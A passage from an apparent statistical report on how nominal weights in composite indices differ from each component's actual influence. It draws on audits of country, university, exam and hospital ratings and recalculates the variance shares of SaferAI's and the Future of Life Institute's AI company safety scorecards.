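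The paper attributes the ordinary composite's failure to the spread of the correlations between indicators, but with unequal weights their level matters too. If every pair of indicators had the same correlation r, the ratio between the squared correlations with the composite would be ((2 + 5r) / (1 + 6r))². This is 4 when r is zero and 1.6 when r is 0.3, even though the spread is zero in both cases. The first population must therefore have had correlations close to zero as well as close to each other. Indicators in a real scorecard are unlikely to be so weakly correlated.

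### Negative weights

The formula puts no limits on the weights, and Beauducel and Kock do not discuss their signs. Suppose a safety score combines a test of refusing harmful requests with a test of resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both indicators are standardised and their correlation is 0.8. The publisher wants jailbreak resistance to have twice the correlation with the composite, so the target vector is (1, 2). Leaving out a common factor, the formula gives

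- refusal: 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6
- jailbreak resistance: 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

The variance of this composite is 0.36 + 1.44 − 2 × 0.6 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.648. Its covariance is −0.6 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.36 with refusal and 0.72 with jailbreak resistance. The squared correlations are 0.36² / 0.648 = 0.20 and 0.72² / 0.648 = 0.80, which match the intended ratio of one to four. But refusal's variance share is −0.6 × 0.36 / 0.648 = −33%, and jailbreak resistance's is 133%. A model that improves by one standard deviation at refusing harmful requests, and is otherwise unchanged, scores 0.6 points lower.

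Reaching the target would have required subtracting refusal from the score. Even with refusal left out, the composite would consist of jailbreak resistance alone, and refusal's squared correlation with it would still be 64%, much more than a quarter of the 100% for jailbreak resistance.

For two indicators with a correlation of r, let q be the smaller target divided by the larger. The weights on the indicators with the smaller and larger targets are proportional to q − r and 1 − qr, respectively. The second weight is always positive, but the first is negative whenever q is less than r, as in the example, where q is 0.5 and r is 0.8. A publisher who wants one squared correlation to be twice the other has a q of 0.71, the square root of a half, and so needs a negative weight if r is above 0.71.

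With more indicators, we compare each indicator's target with the correlation it would have through the others alone. To find that correlation, we predict the indicator from all the others by linear regression, multiply each regression coefficient by the corresponding target, and add up the products. If the sum exceeds the indicator's own target, its weight is negative. This can happen even when all the targets are equal. Suppose two uncorrelated indicators each have a correlation of 0.6 with a third, and every target is set to 1. The regression coefficients for the third indicator are both 0.6, so the sum is 1.2, which exceeds its target. The resulting weights are 67%, 67% and −33%, although the publisher asked for equal contributions.

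The pattern in Beauducel and Kock's simulation has the same problem. If every pair of the five indicators had the same correlation, the three indicators with the smaller target would get negative weights above a correlation of one third. At a correlation of 0.5, those three would each get a weight of −14% and the other two would each get 71%.

Paruolo and colleagues applied their formula to five of the indices they audited, using the declared weights as the intended proportions of the squared correlations. Four of the indices needed negative weights to match those proportions. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, in which two components that were meant to count equally needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

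They reason that their solution is unique, so a negative weight means that no set of positive weights can reach the targets. However, their proof takes the positive square root of each target, which assumes that every indicator correlates positively with the composite. Without that assumption, there can be several solutions. If the two indicators in the example had a correlation of −0.8, their squared correlations with the composite would be in the ratio of one to four with weights of 48% and 52%, but also with weights of 33% and 67%. With the second set, the first indicator correlates negatively with the composite, and squaring hides the sign. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations almost this negative between safety benchmarks, so anyone using the formula on such data should also check the sign of each indicator's correlation with the composite.

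### Targeting variance shares instead

Beauducel and Kock suggest applying their method to exchange-traded funds, where they expect it to make each component contribute to the fund's variance as intended. Finance already has a literature on this problem, called risk budgeting, which uses a different definition of contribution. An investor decides what proportion of a portfolio's risk should come from each asset, then calculates how much of each to hold. If risk is measured by the standard deviation of returns, an asset's proportion of the risk is its variance share.

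For the inverse problem defined this way, Cetingoz, Fermanian and Guéant (2022) prove in *Risk Budgeting Portfolios* that each set of positive target shares has exactly one set of positive weights that produces it. The proof requires every portfolio with no negative weights to carry some risk. For a safety score, this means that no indicator, and no positively weighted combination of indicators, can give every company the same score.

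The proof restates the problem as finding the lowest point of a function. One version of the function is half the variance of the composite minus the sum of bᵢ log wᵢ, where bᵢ is the target share of indicator i. The variance term becomes large when the weights are large, and subtracting the logarithms raises the function without limit as any weight approaches zero. The function is bowl-shaped and has a single lowest point, where every weight is positive. The slope there is zero in every direction, so Cov(xᵢ, y) = bᵢ / wᵢ, or wᵢ Cov(xᵢ, y) = bᵢ. The left side is the indicator's row total in the variance grid, so the row totals match the targets. Dividing the weights by their sum then makes them add up to 100%. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) uses essentially the same function to prove the case of equal shares.

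There is no general formula for these weights. *Some general results on risk budgeting portfolios* (Fassino and Uberti, 2026) calculates them with an algorithm that measures the gap between each asset's contribution and its target, shifts the holdings in proportion to the gaps, and repeats. This is similar to the equalising procedures of 1938 and 1957.

For the refusal and jailbreak tests, with a correlation of 0.8 and an intended ratio of one to four, the two definitions give very different results:

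| Quantity in the ratio 1 to 4 | Weights | Variance shares | Squared correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlations | −100%, 200% | −33%, 133% | 20%, 80% |
| Variance shares | 22%, 78% | 20%, 80% | 77%, 98% |

The weights in the second row are close to the target shares. A publisher who used weights of 20% and 80% would get variance shares of 18% and 82%, so she would hardly need an adjustment.

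Unequal spreads require larger adjustments to the weights. In the toy score of three models, truthfulness varies far less than the other two indicators. If the publisher wants each indicator to account for a third of the variance, and leaves the results as percentages, the weights must be 25% for refusal, 12.5% for harmless answering and 62.5% for truthfulness. A model could then make up for losing five points on harmless answering by gaining one point on truthfulness. All the weights are positive, but by fixing the variance shares, the publisher has given up control over how many points on one indicator offset a point on another.

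### Searching for positive weights

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, also use the correlation ratio. They rescale the ratios to add up to 1, then search numerically for the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the rescaled ratios and the targets. Unlike the formula, the search can account for curved relationships. It is not guaranteed to find a solution, and any solution it finds may not be unique, but it found a solution in each of their test cases when they allowed negative weights.

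One of these cases is the Resource Governance Index, which scores 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and mining. Its publisher gives reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and the other three components 0.2 each. Correlations between the four components range from 0.41 to 0.82.

| | Legal setting | Reporting practices | Safeguards | Enabling environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weight, also the target | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
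| Rescaled correlation ratio with published weights | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Weight with no restriction | 0.12 | 1.30 | −0.46 | 0.05 |
| Rescaled correlation ratio with positive weights only | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Without restrictions, the search reaches the targets, but better safeguards then lower a country's score. When Becker and colleagues require positive weights, the search puts almost all the weight on one of the four components, reporting practices. It still misses the targets, and South Africa falls 31 places. Becker and colleagues infer that the index could do without the other three components, because reporting practices are correlated with them and so already carry their information. By variance shares, this version of the index is almost entirely a measure of reporting practices. The correlation ratios look fairly balanced only because they also assign importance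 to components that the formula leaves out.

The Good Country Index, which combines seven equally weighted components, gives a similar result. Its component for international peace and security correlates negatively with the other six. Without restrictions, the calculated weights are negative for that component and for culture. Restricting the weights to positive values leaves three of the seven at or near zero. The search works much better for an index of how well 4,789 European drainage basins retain water. Its five indicators are weakly correlated, and positive weights between 0.10 and 0.29 make their correlation ratios equal.

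Becker and colleagues advise against applying optimised weights blindly and recommend using them to learn about an index. They also describe a simpler compromise, which the developers of the Global Innovation Index have used since 2012. Each indicator gets a weight of either 0.5 or 1, chosen so that the indicators explain similar amounts of variance in their component. This balances the indicators only approximately, but the developers can explain the weights to the public.

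Nguyen also restricts the weights to between 0 and 1, but he drops the fixed target and searches for weights that equal the importance they produce. For four indicators with known correlations, he obtains weights of 30%, 39%, 14% and 17%, which match the indicators' rescaled squared correlations with the composite. The printed weights then describe importance accurately, but the publisher no longer chooses how important each indicator is, because the correlations and the measure of importance determine it. When Nguyen applied the method to the equally weighted Human Development Index of 2018, measuring importance only by each component's independent contribution, life expectancy got a weight of 58%, education 18% and income 24%.

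### New cohorts and small cohorts

All these methods calculate weights from the correlations or scores of a particular cohort, so the publisher must recalculate the weights whenever a company joins or leaves, or the companies' results change. Suppose a publisher uses the target vector (1, 2) for two standardised indicators whose correlation is 0.4 in one edition and 0.6 in the next. The first indicator's purely analytic weight falls from 11% to −17%, so an improvement on that indicator would raise a company's score in the first edition but lower it in the second. If the publisher instead sets variance shares of 20% and 80%, the first indicator's weight falls only from 27% to 24%.

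Changes of this size are expected in a small cohort. With nine companies and a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.27 by the usual approximation. In Nguyen's simulations with normally distributed indicators, the optimised weights became stable and close to their true values only with about 400 or more observations.

If a cohort has no more systems than indicators, the correlation matrix has no inverse, so the formula for squared correlations can't be used. Stelling and colleagues' data, with twelve companies and 65 criteria, have far too few companies for the formula. The toy score has the same problem, with three models and three indicators. After standardisation, each model's truthfulness is the sum of its refusal and its harmless answering, so truthfulness's correlation with any composite is the sum of the other two correlations. The three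 squared correlations therefore can't be equal, whatever the weights. Equal variance shares are still possible, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% on the standardised indicators.

Beauducel and Kock's script handles a missing inverse by adding 0.000001 to each diagonal entry of the matrix. With equal targets, this gives the toy indicators weights of about 577, 577 and −577. The weighted indicators almost cancel, leaving a composite whose correlations with the indicators are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. But the script reports all three correlations as 0.002, because it calculates them from the formula rather than from the scores.

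A publisher could avoid recalculating the weights by keeping those from one edition. Scores would then remain comparable between editions if the scaling also stayed fixed, but the contributions would drift from their targets as the cohort changed.

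## What audits of published indices found

The longest record of checking weights against results is outside AI, in country and university indices, examinations and hospital ratings. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits indices at their publishers' request and has advised on more than 100, according to Sustainable Development Report's *Behind the numbers*. Two of the Centre's researchers co-wrote a detailed comparison of six indices.

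### Six indices

Paruolo and colleagues estimated a correlation ratio for every component of the six indices. This ratio is the share of the composite's variance that would be expected to disappear if that component could be held fixed. They plotted the composite against each component and drew a curve by kernel regression, which fits a separate straight line around each point and counts nearby countries or universities most. They then divided the variance of the curve's height by the variance of the composite to estimate the ratio. The estimate depends on how smooth the curve is, so they chose the width of the neighbourhood around each point by leaving out each country or university in turn and checking how well the others predicted its score. They also recorded the lowest and highest estimates over 50 widths.

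The auditors summarised each index in one number. They divided each component's weight and correlation ratio by those of the component with the largest nominal weight, then reported the largest difference between the two results for any component. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the component with the largest weight is income, which has a correlation ratio of 0.84. School enrolment has a third of income's weight, but its correlation ratio of 0.81 is 96% of income's. The discrepancy is therefore 0.96 − 0.33 = 0.63.

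| Index | Cohort | Nominal weights | Correlation ratios | Discrepancy | Range over all widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic Ranking of World Universities, 2008 | 503 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | 400 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.55 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 142 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
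| Human Development Index, 2010 | 169 | 0.33 each | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Index of African Governance, 2008 | 53 | 0.20 each | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.57 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 151 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.38 to 0.98 |

The four components of the 2009 Human Development Index have very different weights but almost equal correlation ratios. Their correlations with one another are 0.70 or higher, so each ranks the countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". But if the four components had the same standard deviation, the published correlations would imply variance shares of 33% for life expectancy, 22% for literacy, 11% for enrolment and 34% for income, almost exactly the nominal weights. Enrolment would contribute only about a ninth of the variance, yet it predicts a country's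 score well because countries with high enrolment also tend to have high income, literacy and life expectancy.

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme, which publishes the index, replaced the ordinary average with a geometric mean, so that strength in one dimension would make up less fully for weakness in another. The discrepancy for that edition is only 0.07 because the audit compared three equally weighted dimensions. For 2009 it compared four unequally weighted indicators, treating the two parts of education, literacy and enrolment, as separate components with smaller weights. Health, education and income each counted for a third in both editions, and the correlation ratios were close to equal both times. The geometric mean doesn't explain the small discrepancy, since Paruolo and colleagues found the dimensions just as balanced under an ordinary average. Any publisher whose components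 all correlate strongly with the total could do well on this test by weighting them equally.

Unequal weights produce a discrepancy on this test even when neither spread nor correlation distorts anything. Correlation ratios depend on squared weights, so two standardised, uncorrelated components weighted 2 to 1 have a discrepancy of 0.25. Both university rankings have unequal weights, so zero is not a natural benchmark for them. Paruolo and colleagues judge the Academic Ranking more consistent with its declared weights than the Times Higher Education ranking, but the difference between 0.36 and 0.42 is small and the ranges overlap.

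The Times Higher Education ranking represented teaching by the ratio of teachers to students, with a weight of 0.20. When the six indicators' correlation ratios are rescaled to add up to 1, this indicator's is 0.09. The two opinion surveys, one of academics and one of employers, have a combined weight of 0.50 and a combined rescaled ratio of 0.61. The employer survey has a quarter of the academic survey's weight but two thirds of its correlation ratio, and the difference between these fractions is the discrepancy of 0.42. If the indicators had equal standard deviations, the teacher-student ratio's variance share would be about 13%, still below its weight, while the employer survey's would be about 10%, the same as its weight.

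The Index of African Governance has the smallest cohort and the least certain estimates. The correlation ratio for participation and human rights ranges from 0.43 to 1.00 depending on neighbourhood width. Rule of law appears to have more influence than the other four domains, at 0.76 against 0.50 to 0.63, but the discrepancy could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.57, which is weak evidence of imbalance.

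### An index that gave up its overall score

The Sustainable Society Index had the largest discrepancy. Its publisher gave the same weight to two domains, sustainable use of resources and sustainable world, but their correlation ratios were 0.64 and 0.06. A second rule for choosing the width gives 0.64 and 0.10, so the difference is at least sixfold either way. (In the text of the journal version, as in the preprint, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli give 67% and 9%, but only the figures in their table reproduce the discrepancy of 0.91.)

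They attribute the gap to negative correlations between the domains, the strongest of which is −0.62. They were in contact with the developers and thought the 2010 edition considerably better. Becker and colleagues report that a later audit went further and concluded that indicators with negative correlations belong in a scoreboard and not in an average. The Sustainable Society Foundation writes in its *Sustainable Society Index 2014* (2014) that the Joint Research Centre strongly advised it not to combine its scores for human and environmental wellbeing, because the two are negatively correlated. The current version, TH Köln's *Sustainable Society Index*, has no overall score.

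Countries that do well on human wellbeing tend to do badly on environmental wellbeing, and an average hides this whatever its weights. The audit was useful because it drew the publisher's attention to this conflict between its goals, which reweighting would not have resolved. None of the calculations showed that Sustainable World deserved more influence or that its data were poor.

### Spread and correlation as separate causes

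Two of the later audits by Becker and colleagues nearly isolate the two causes of a mismatch. The Good Country Index ranks 125 countries on each of seven components and averages the ranks. Apart from ties, the ranks have the same variance on every component, so any imbalance must come from the relationships between components. The weights are equal, but the rescaled correlation ratios run from 0.017 for international peace and security to 0.235 for culture and for world order.

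The Water Retention Index covers European drainage basins, and its components are weakly correlated. Their rescaled ratios range from 0.096 for groundwater to 0.313 for slope, and unequal spreads are probably the main reason. Standardising the components would therefore do much to balance this index but almost nothing to balance the Good Country Index.

### University rankings and redundant indicators

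Soh (2012), in *Profiling universities, not only ranking them*, compared each indicator's nominal weight with the variance in total scores it predicted among the top 100 universities in three rankings. He used stepwise regression, which starts with the indicator that best predicts the total and then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the prediction. In the 2010 Academic Ranking, articles in *Nature* and *Science*, with a nominal weight of 20%, predicted 86% of the variance. Prizewinning alumni, with a nominal weight of 10%, predicted another 8%. Soh called the other four indicators redundant for ranking purposes.

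The 86% depends heavily on the order of entry. The number of highly cited researchers would predict 75% by itself, but it has a correlation of 0.87 with articles in *Nature* and *Science*, which enter first and take the credit for everything the two have in common. Soh's correlations are also enough to calculate the variance shares that the published weights would give if the ranking's builders standardised the indicators:

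| Indicator (all figures in %) | Nominal weight | Stepwise regression | Squared correlation with the composite | Variance share if standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni with major prizes | 10 | 8 | 60 | 9 |
| Staff with major prizes | 20 | not entered | 71 | 20 |
| Highly cited researchers | 20 | not entered | 75 | 22 |
| Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 20 | 86 | 86 | 23 |
| Articles in citation indexes | 20 | not entered | 37 | 17 |
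| Performance per member of staff | 10 | not entered | 54 | 9 |

The shares in the last column are close to the nominal weights, so the correlations alone would cause little distortion. The actual ranking doesn't standardise its indicators, so its real shares may be further from the nominal weights. Soh's result shows that two indicators are enough to predict this ranking, which is useful if data are expensive to collect. It does not show that the other four contribute nothing to the scores, and Soh recommends keeping them to describe each university's strengths and weaknesses.

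Soh's analysis of the 2008 ranking that Quacquarelli Symonds published with Times Higher Education includes the teacher-student ratio, which Paruolo and colleagues had found to have little influence. Soh attributes 22% of the variance to it, slightly more than its nominal weight of 20%, whereas their rescaled figure is 9%. Soh used 100 universities and measured how much variance the indicator explains beyond the academic survey. Paruolo and colleagues used 400 and measured the indicator's overall association with the total score. An auditor could therefore report either that teaching had about its intended influence or that it had less than half of it.

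The indicators that look redundant can also change from one edition to the next. Soh's procedure kept teaching and citations in the 2010 edition of the separate ranking that Times Higher Education began after ending that partnership. For the 2013–14 edition, Soh (2015), in *Multicolinearity and indicator redundancy problem in world university rankings*, built a substitute score from research and citations. When two indicators are strongly correlated, a small change in the data can determine which one the procedure selects first.

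*Nominal versus Attained Weights in Universitas 21 Ranking* (2014) reports that standardising the indicators before weighting removes the discrepancy between nominal and attained weights in Universitas 21, a ranking of national higher education systems. The paper tests this with multiple regression. But if a regression includes every indicator in the formula, each standardised coefficient equals the indicator's nominal weight times its standard deviation, divided by the composite's standard deviation. Standardising the indicators therefore always makes the coefficients proportional to the weights, however the indicators correlate. A test based on these coefficients can detect unequal spreads but not the kind of imbalance found in the Good Country Index.

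### Examinations

Exam boards use the variance share itself. Neil Stringer calculated it for whole papers and single questions in *The achieved weightings of assessment objectives as a source of validity evidence*, which England's exams regulator commissioned.

Some exam components missed their intended weights by a wide margin. In Additional Applied Science, a course for 16-year-olds, the written paper was meant to count for 40% but counted for about 25%. In A-level physical education, taken at 18, the first-year practical counted for less than half of its intended 20%. Stringer's explanation is that students choose the subject because they are good at the practical side, so most of them do well and their marks vary little. He finds it perverse that the part of the course that attracts students contributes so little to their final grades.

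The practical component contributes little to the differences between students, but a high practical mark still brings each of them closer to a better grade. *A more generally useful measure of the weight of examination components* proposes a measure based on the value of marks, intended for examinations that grade candidates against a fixed standard as well as those that grade them against one another.

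Other mismatches come from the design of the qualification. The first-year units of an A-level were easier than the second-year units and separated students less well, so the second year tended to count for more than the intended half of the result. Stringer doesn't think this is necessarily undesirable, because the harder material may deserve more influence.

A question's variance share can differ from its nominal weight even when every question works equally well. In one media studies exam, four short questions were worth 15% of the marks each and an essay was worth 40%, but the essay's variance share among 7,184 students was 49%. The standard deviation of every question was already between 17% and 19% of its maximum mark, though Stringer suggests that better short questions might correct such an imbalance. If all five questions had exactly equal spreads per mark and every pair had a correlation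 of 0.3, the essay's share would still be 49%. This is because the essay's covariance with the total includes its own variance, which grows with the square of its weight. Large components therefore tend to have variance shares above their nominal weights, and small components below.

Stringer recommends using such results to improve the design of courses and exam papers, as long as questions still measure the right skills. He treats achieved weights as one source of evidence about validity, which depends on what people use the grades for. An employer hiring a sports coach, for example, might care far more about the underweighted practical than a university would.

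### Hospital star ratings

In the United States, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) rates hospitals from one to five stars, using several groups of measures. For years it estimated the weights within each group with a latent variable model, which assumes that one hidden quality drives all the measures in a group. As Chicago Booth explains, the model gives more weight to measures that are correlated with one another, whether or not they are good indicators of a hospital's performance.

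Rush University Medical Center in Chicago calculated that one of the eight safety measures accounted for about 98% of a hospital's safety performance, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*. In the first four releases, that measure was PSI-90, which combines several kinds of patient safety events. When correlations changed in the data for the July 2018 ratings, the dominant measure became complications after hip and knee replacements. Hospital Peer Review's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* reports that CMS disputed Rush's findings.

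According to a comment letter published by ASHE (2019), a society for hospital engineers, the two measures had dominated the group although infections were probably a higher priority. This objection rests on a judgement about patients' safety that cannot be derived from the 98% figure. The letter also includes complaints that hospitals had almost no way to predict how their results would affect their stars, and that a hospital could improve an aspect of care and then see its rating fall.

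CMS did change the formula. The new method standardises the measures and takes a simple average within each group, according to slides by AAMC (2021), the association of American medical schools. The slides describe the old model as hard to understand and its weights as unpredictable. Under the new method, a measure's weight depends on how many measures in the group a hospital has scores for. Each safety measure counts for an eighth of the group score at a hospital with all eight scores, but a quarter at a hospital with only four.

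## Safety scorecards of AI companies, recalculated

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both publish each company's results on each part of their scorecards, which is enough to calculate each part's share of the variance in the overall scores. Neither reports these shares, so all the shares below are new calculations from those results.

### How SaferAI scores company frameworks

In a safety framework, an AI company describes how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of companies promised to publish one. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scores the twelve that did. In the March 2026 version, Stelling and colleagues judge only the framework's text, so a company with good internal practices but a vague framework gets a low score.

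The scorecard has four dimensions, each with a nominal weight of 25%. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would trigger a response. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

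The dimensions contain 65 criteria, and a criterion's nominal weight is the product of the weights above it. For example, having a board committee that oversees risk counts for 2.5% of the total, because it is half of the section on oversight, which is a fifth of governance, which is a quarter of the total. Each criterion is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. On a few criteria, companies can reach the same goal by different routes and get credit for the better one, so the total is not strictly a weighted sum of 65 scores. It is, however, a plain average of the dimension scores.

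| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
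| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

Averaging the four dimension scores and rounding reproduces all twelve overall scores. (SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that comes third, and discloses this.)

### Where the differences in SaferAI's scores come from

Treatment and governance together account for 63% of the variance, although their combined weight is 50%. All figures in the table below are percentages except the standard deviations, which are in points, and the correlations. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

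| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Standard deviation | 8.3 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
| Correlation with the overall score | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| **Variance share** | **20** | **17** | **31** | **32** |
| Share if the dimensions were uncorrelated | 17 | 13 | 33 | 38 |
| Share if all four had the same spread | 26 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
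| Squared correlation, rescaled to total 100 | 24 | 22 | 29 | 25 |

The imbalance arises because companies' scores vary much more in governance, where they run from 7 to 49, than in analysis, where they run from 5 to 28. If the dimensions kept these spreads but were uncorrelated, governance would account for three times as much of the variance as analysis.

The correlations make the shares more equal. Identification and analysis correlate at 0.91, because companies that describe risks in detail also tend to say how they will measure them. Treatment and governance correlate at 0.74. Correlations between the two pairs are weaker, from 0.38 to 0.56, partly because of companies like xAI, which scores 22 on identification but only 5 on treatment, and Microsoft, which scores 7 on identification and 28 on treatment.

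All these correlations are positive, so every cross term adds to the variance, and the dimensions with small spreads gain the most in proportion. Identification's squared term is 6% of the variance of the overall score, and its cross terms add another 14%, including 5 percentage points from its correlation with analysis. Governance's squared term is 14%, and its cross terms add 17%, including 10 percentage points from its correlation with treatment. Governance gains more in absolute terms, but including the cross terms lowers its share of the total from 38% to 32%.

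If the four dimensions had equal spreads, governance would have the smallest share. Its wide spread may reflect real differences between companies, since a framework either sets up a risk committee or doesn't. It may also reflect the scoring, because one researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did it for the other three dimensions. Two more researchers then checked all the scores for consistency between companies, but that check would not necessarily reveal that scores on one dimension covered more of the scale than scores on another.

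Stelling and colleagues also publish a detailed table of results, in which a few dimension scores differ slightly. For instance, OpenAI has 39 for governance instead of 35, and Meta has 30 for analysis instead of 27. These scores give variance shares of 20%, 16%, 30% and 34%, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

### Whether governance counts for too much

Governance has a nominal weight of 25% but a variance share of 32%, so by that measure it counts for more than SaferAI intended. With squared correlations, rescaled to add up to 100%, its share is 25%, the same as its weight. By both measures, treatment counts for more than its weight and analysis for less.

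Governance scores differ widely between companies but are a mediocre guide to overall scores. Google DeepMind is fifth overall but third from last on governance. Naver is second from last overall but beats Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on governance. Because of such cases, governance correlates less with the overall score than treatment does, even though governance scores vary more.

Governance also determines which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall. It is 3.5 points ahead on governance and 0.75 ahead on treatment, but 1.5 behind on identification and 1.75 behind on analysis. The 25% from the squared correlations does not reflect this effect on the ranking.

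Squared correlations allow a comparison with the six indices that Paruolo and colleagues audited. When all the weights are equal, their measure of discrepancy is one minus the ratio of the smallest correlation ratio to the largest. With squared correlations in place of correlation ratios, SaferAI's discrepancy is 0.24, much higher than the 0.07 they found for the 2010 Human Development Index but lower than the 0.34 for the Index of African Governance.

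### Inside the four dimensions

Because variance shares add up, the detailed results also show which parts of each dimension matter most. This table shows the six parts where shares and weights are most informative to compare:

| Part of SaferAI's score | Dimension | Nominal weight | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks and safeguards | Treatment | 12.5% | 18% |
| Covering the known risks | Identification | 10% | 13% |
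| Modelling how risks lead to harm | Identification | 10% | 7% |
| Setting a risk tolerance | Analysis | 8.8% | 3% |
| Internal and external audit | Governance | 5% | 9% |
| Searching for unknown risks | Identification | 5% | 0% |

Audit has nearly twice the influence that its weight suggests, because audit marks vary widely between companies and tend to be higher for those that do well overall. G42 and Anthropic commit to outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, while NVIDIA gets zero for both internal and external audit.

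Setting a risk tolerance, which means stating the maximum risk a company will accept, has almost as much weight as modelling risks, but no company scores above 22% on it and eight of the twelve score 7% or less. Searching for unknown risks, by having testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers, has the same weight as audit. Nine companies score zero on this search, and the highest score is Amazon's 10%. The search's variance share rounds to 0.0%, partly because the three companies with any marks are spread across the middle of the ranking.

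### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies, including four that have not published a safety framework. Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven experts graded the companies. Each expert gave a company one letter grade for a whole domain, and not every expert graded every domain. The domain's score is the average of the grades it received, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain has a nominal weight of one sixth (16.7%).

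The indicators have no fixed weights. If reviewers treated the indicators within a domain as equally important, each of the four on existential safety would count for 4.2% of the total and each of the ten on information sharing for 1.7%. But the reviewers could emphasise whatever they thought mattered most, and their individual grades are confidential. Outsiders can therefore divide the variance among the six domains but not among the 37 indicators.

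The index partly depends on SaferAI's scorecard. Its domain on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's four dimensions as indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though the panel does its own grading. The panel ranks the frameworks of the five companies on both scorecards in the same order as SaferAI, except that it puts Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead to its firmer commitments to model risks and to monitor models after release.

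| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Published score | Score from letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
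| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 | 0.12 |

### What the letters leave out

The Future of Life Institute publishes overall scores to two decimals but gives only letter grades for the domains. On its scale, an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus. The last column of the table averages the domain grades on this scale, and the average is 0.06 to 0.31 points below the published score for every company.

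The reason is almost certainly that the letters are rounded down. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its overall grade is a C+. xAI got an F for 0.65, although that is close to a D− (0.7). The same rule fits the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, where Alibaba Cloud got a D− for 0.98, just below a D (1.0). A domain grade of F could therefore stand for anything from zero to just under 0.7, so companies with many Fs lose the most when we convert letters back into numbers. The conversion even reverses the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

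A simple correction is to put each letter at the middle of its band, so that an F counts as 0.35 and a C+ as 2.5. The averages then come within about 0.1 of all nine published scores. No variance share changes by more than 1.3 percentage points. The results below use the uncorrected letter values, but the corrected values would lead to the same conclusions.

| Domain | Standard deviation | Correlation with the overall score | Variance share | Share of the average shortfall from an A |
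|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.08 | 0.94 | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| Current harms | 0.96 | 0.82 | 14.6% | 15.5% |
| Safety frameworks | 0.98 | 0.96 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Existential safety | 0.61 | 0.95 | 10.7% | 20.5% |
| Governance | 1.10 | 0.97 | 19.8% | 17.3% |
| Information sharing | 1.01 | 0.99 | 18.5% | 13.7% |

Five of the six variance shares are within about three points of the nominal weight. The domains all correlate strongly with the overall score, so differences in correlation can distort the shares only slightly, and most of the domains have similar spreads.

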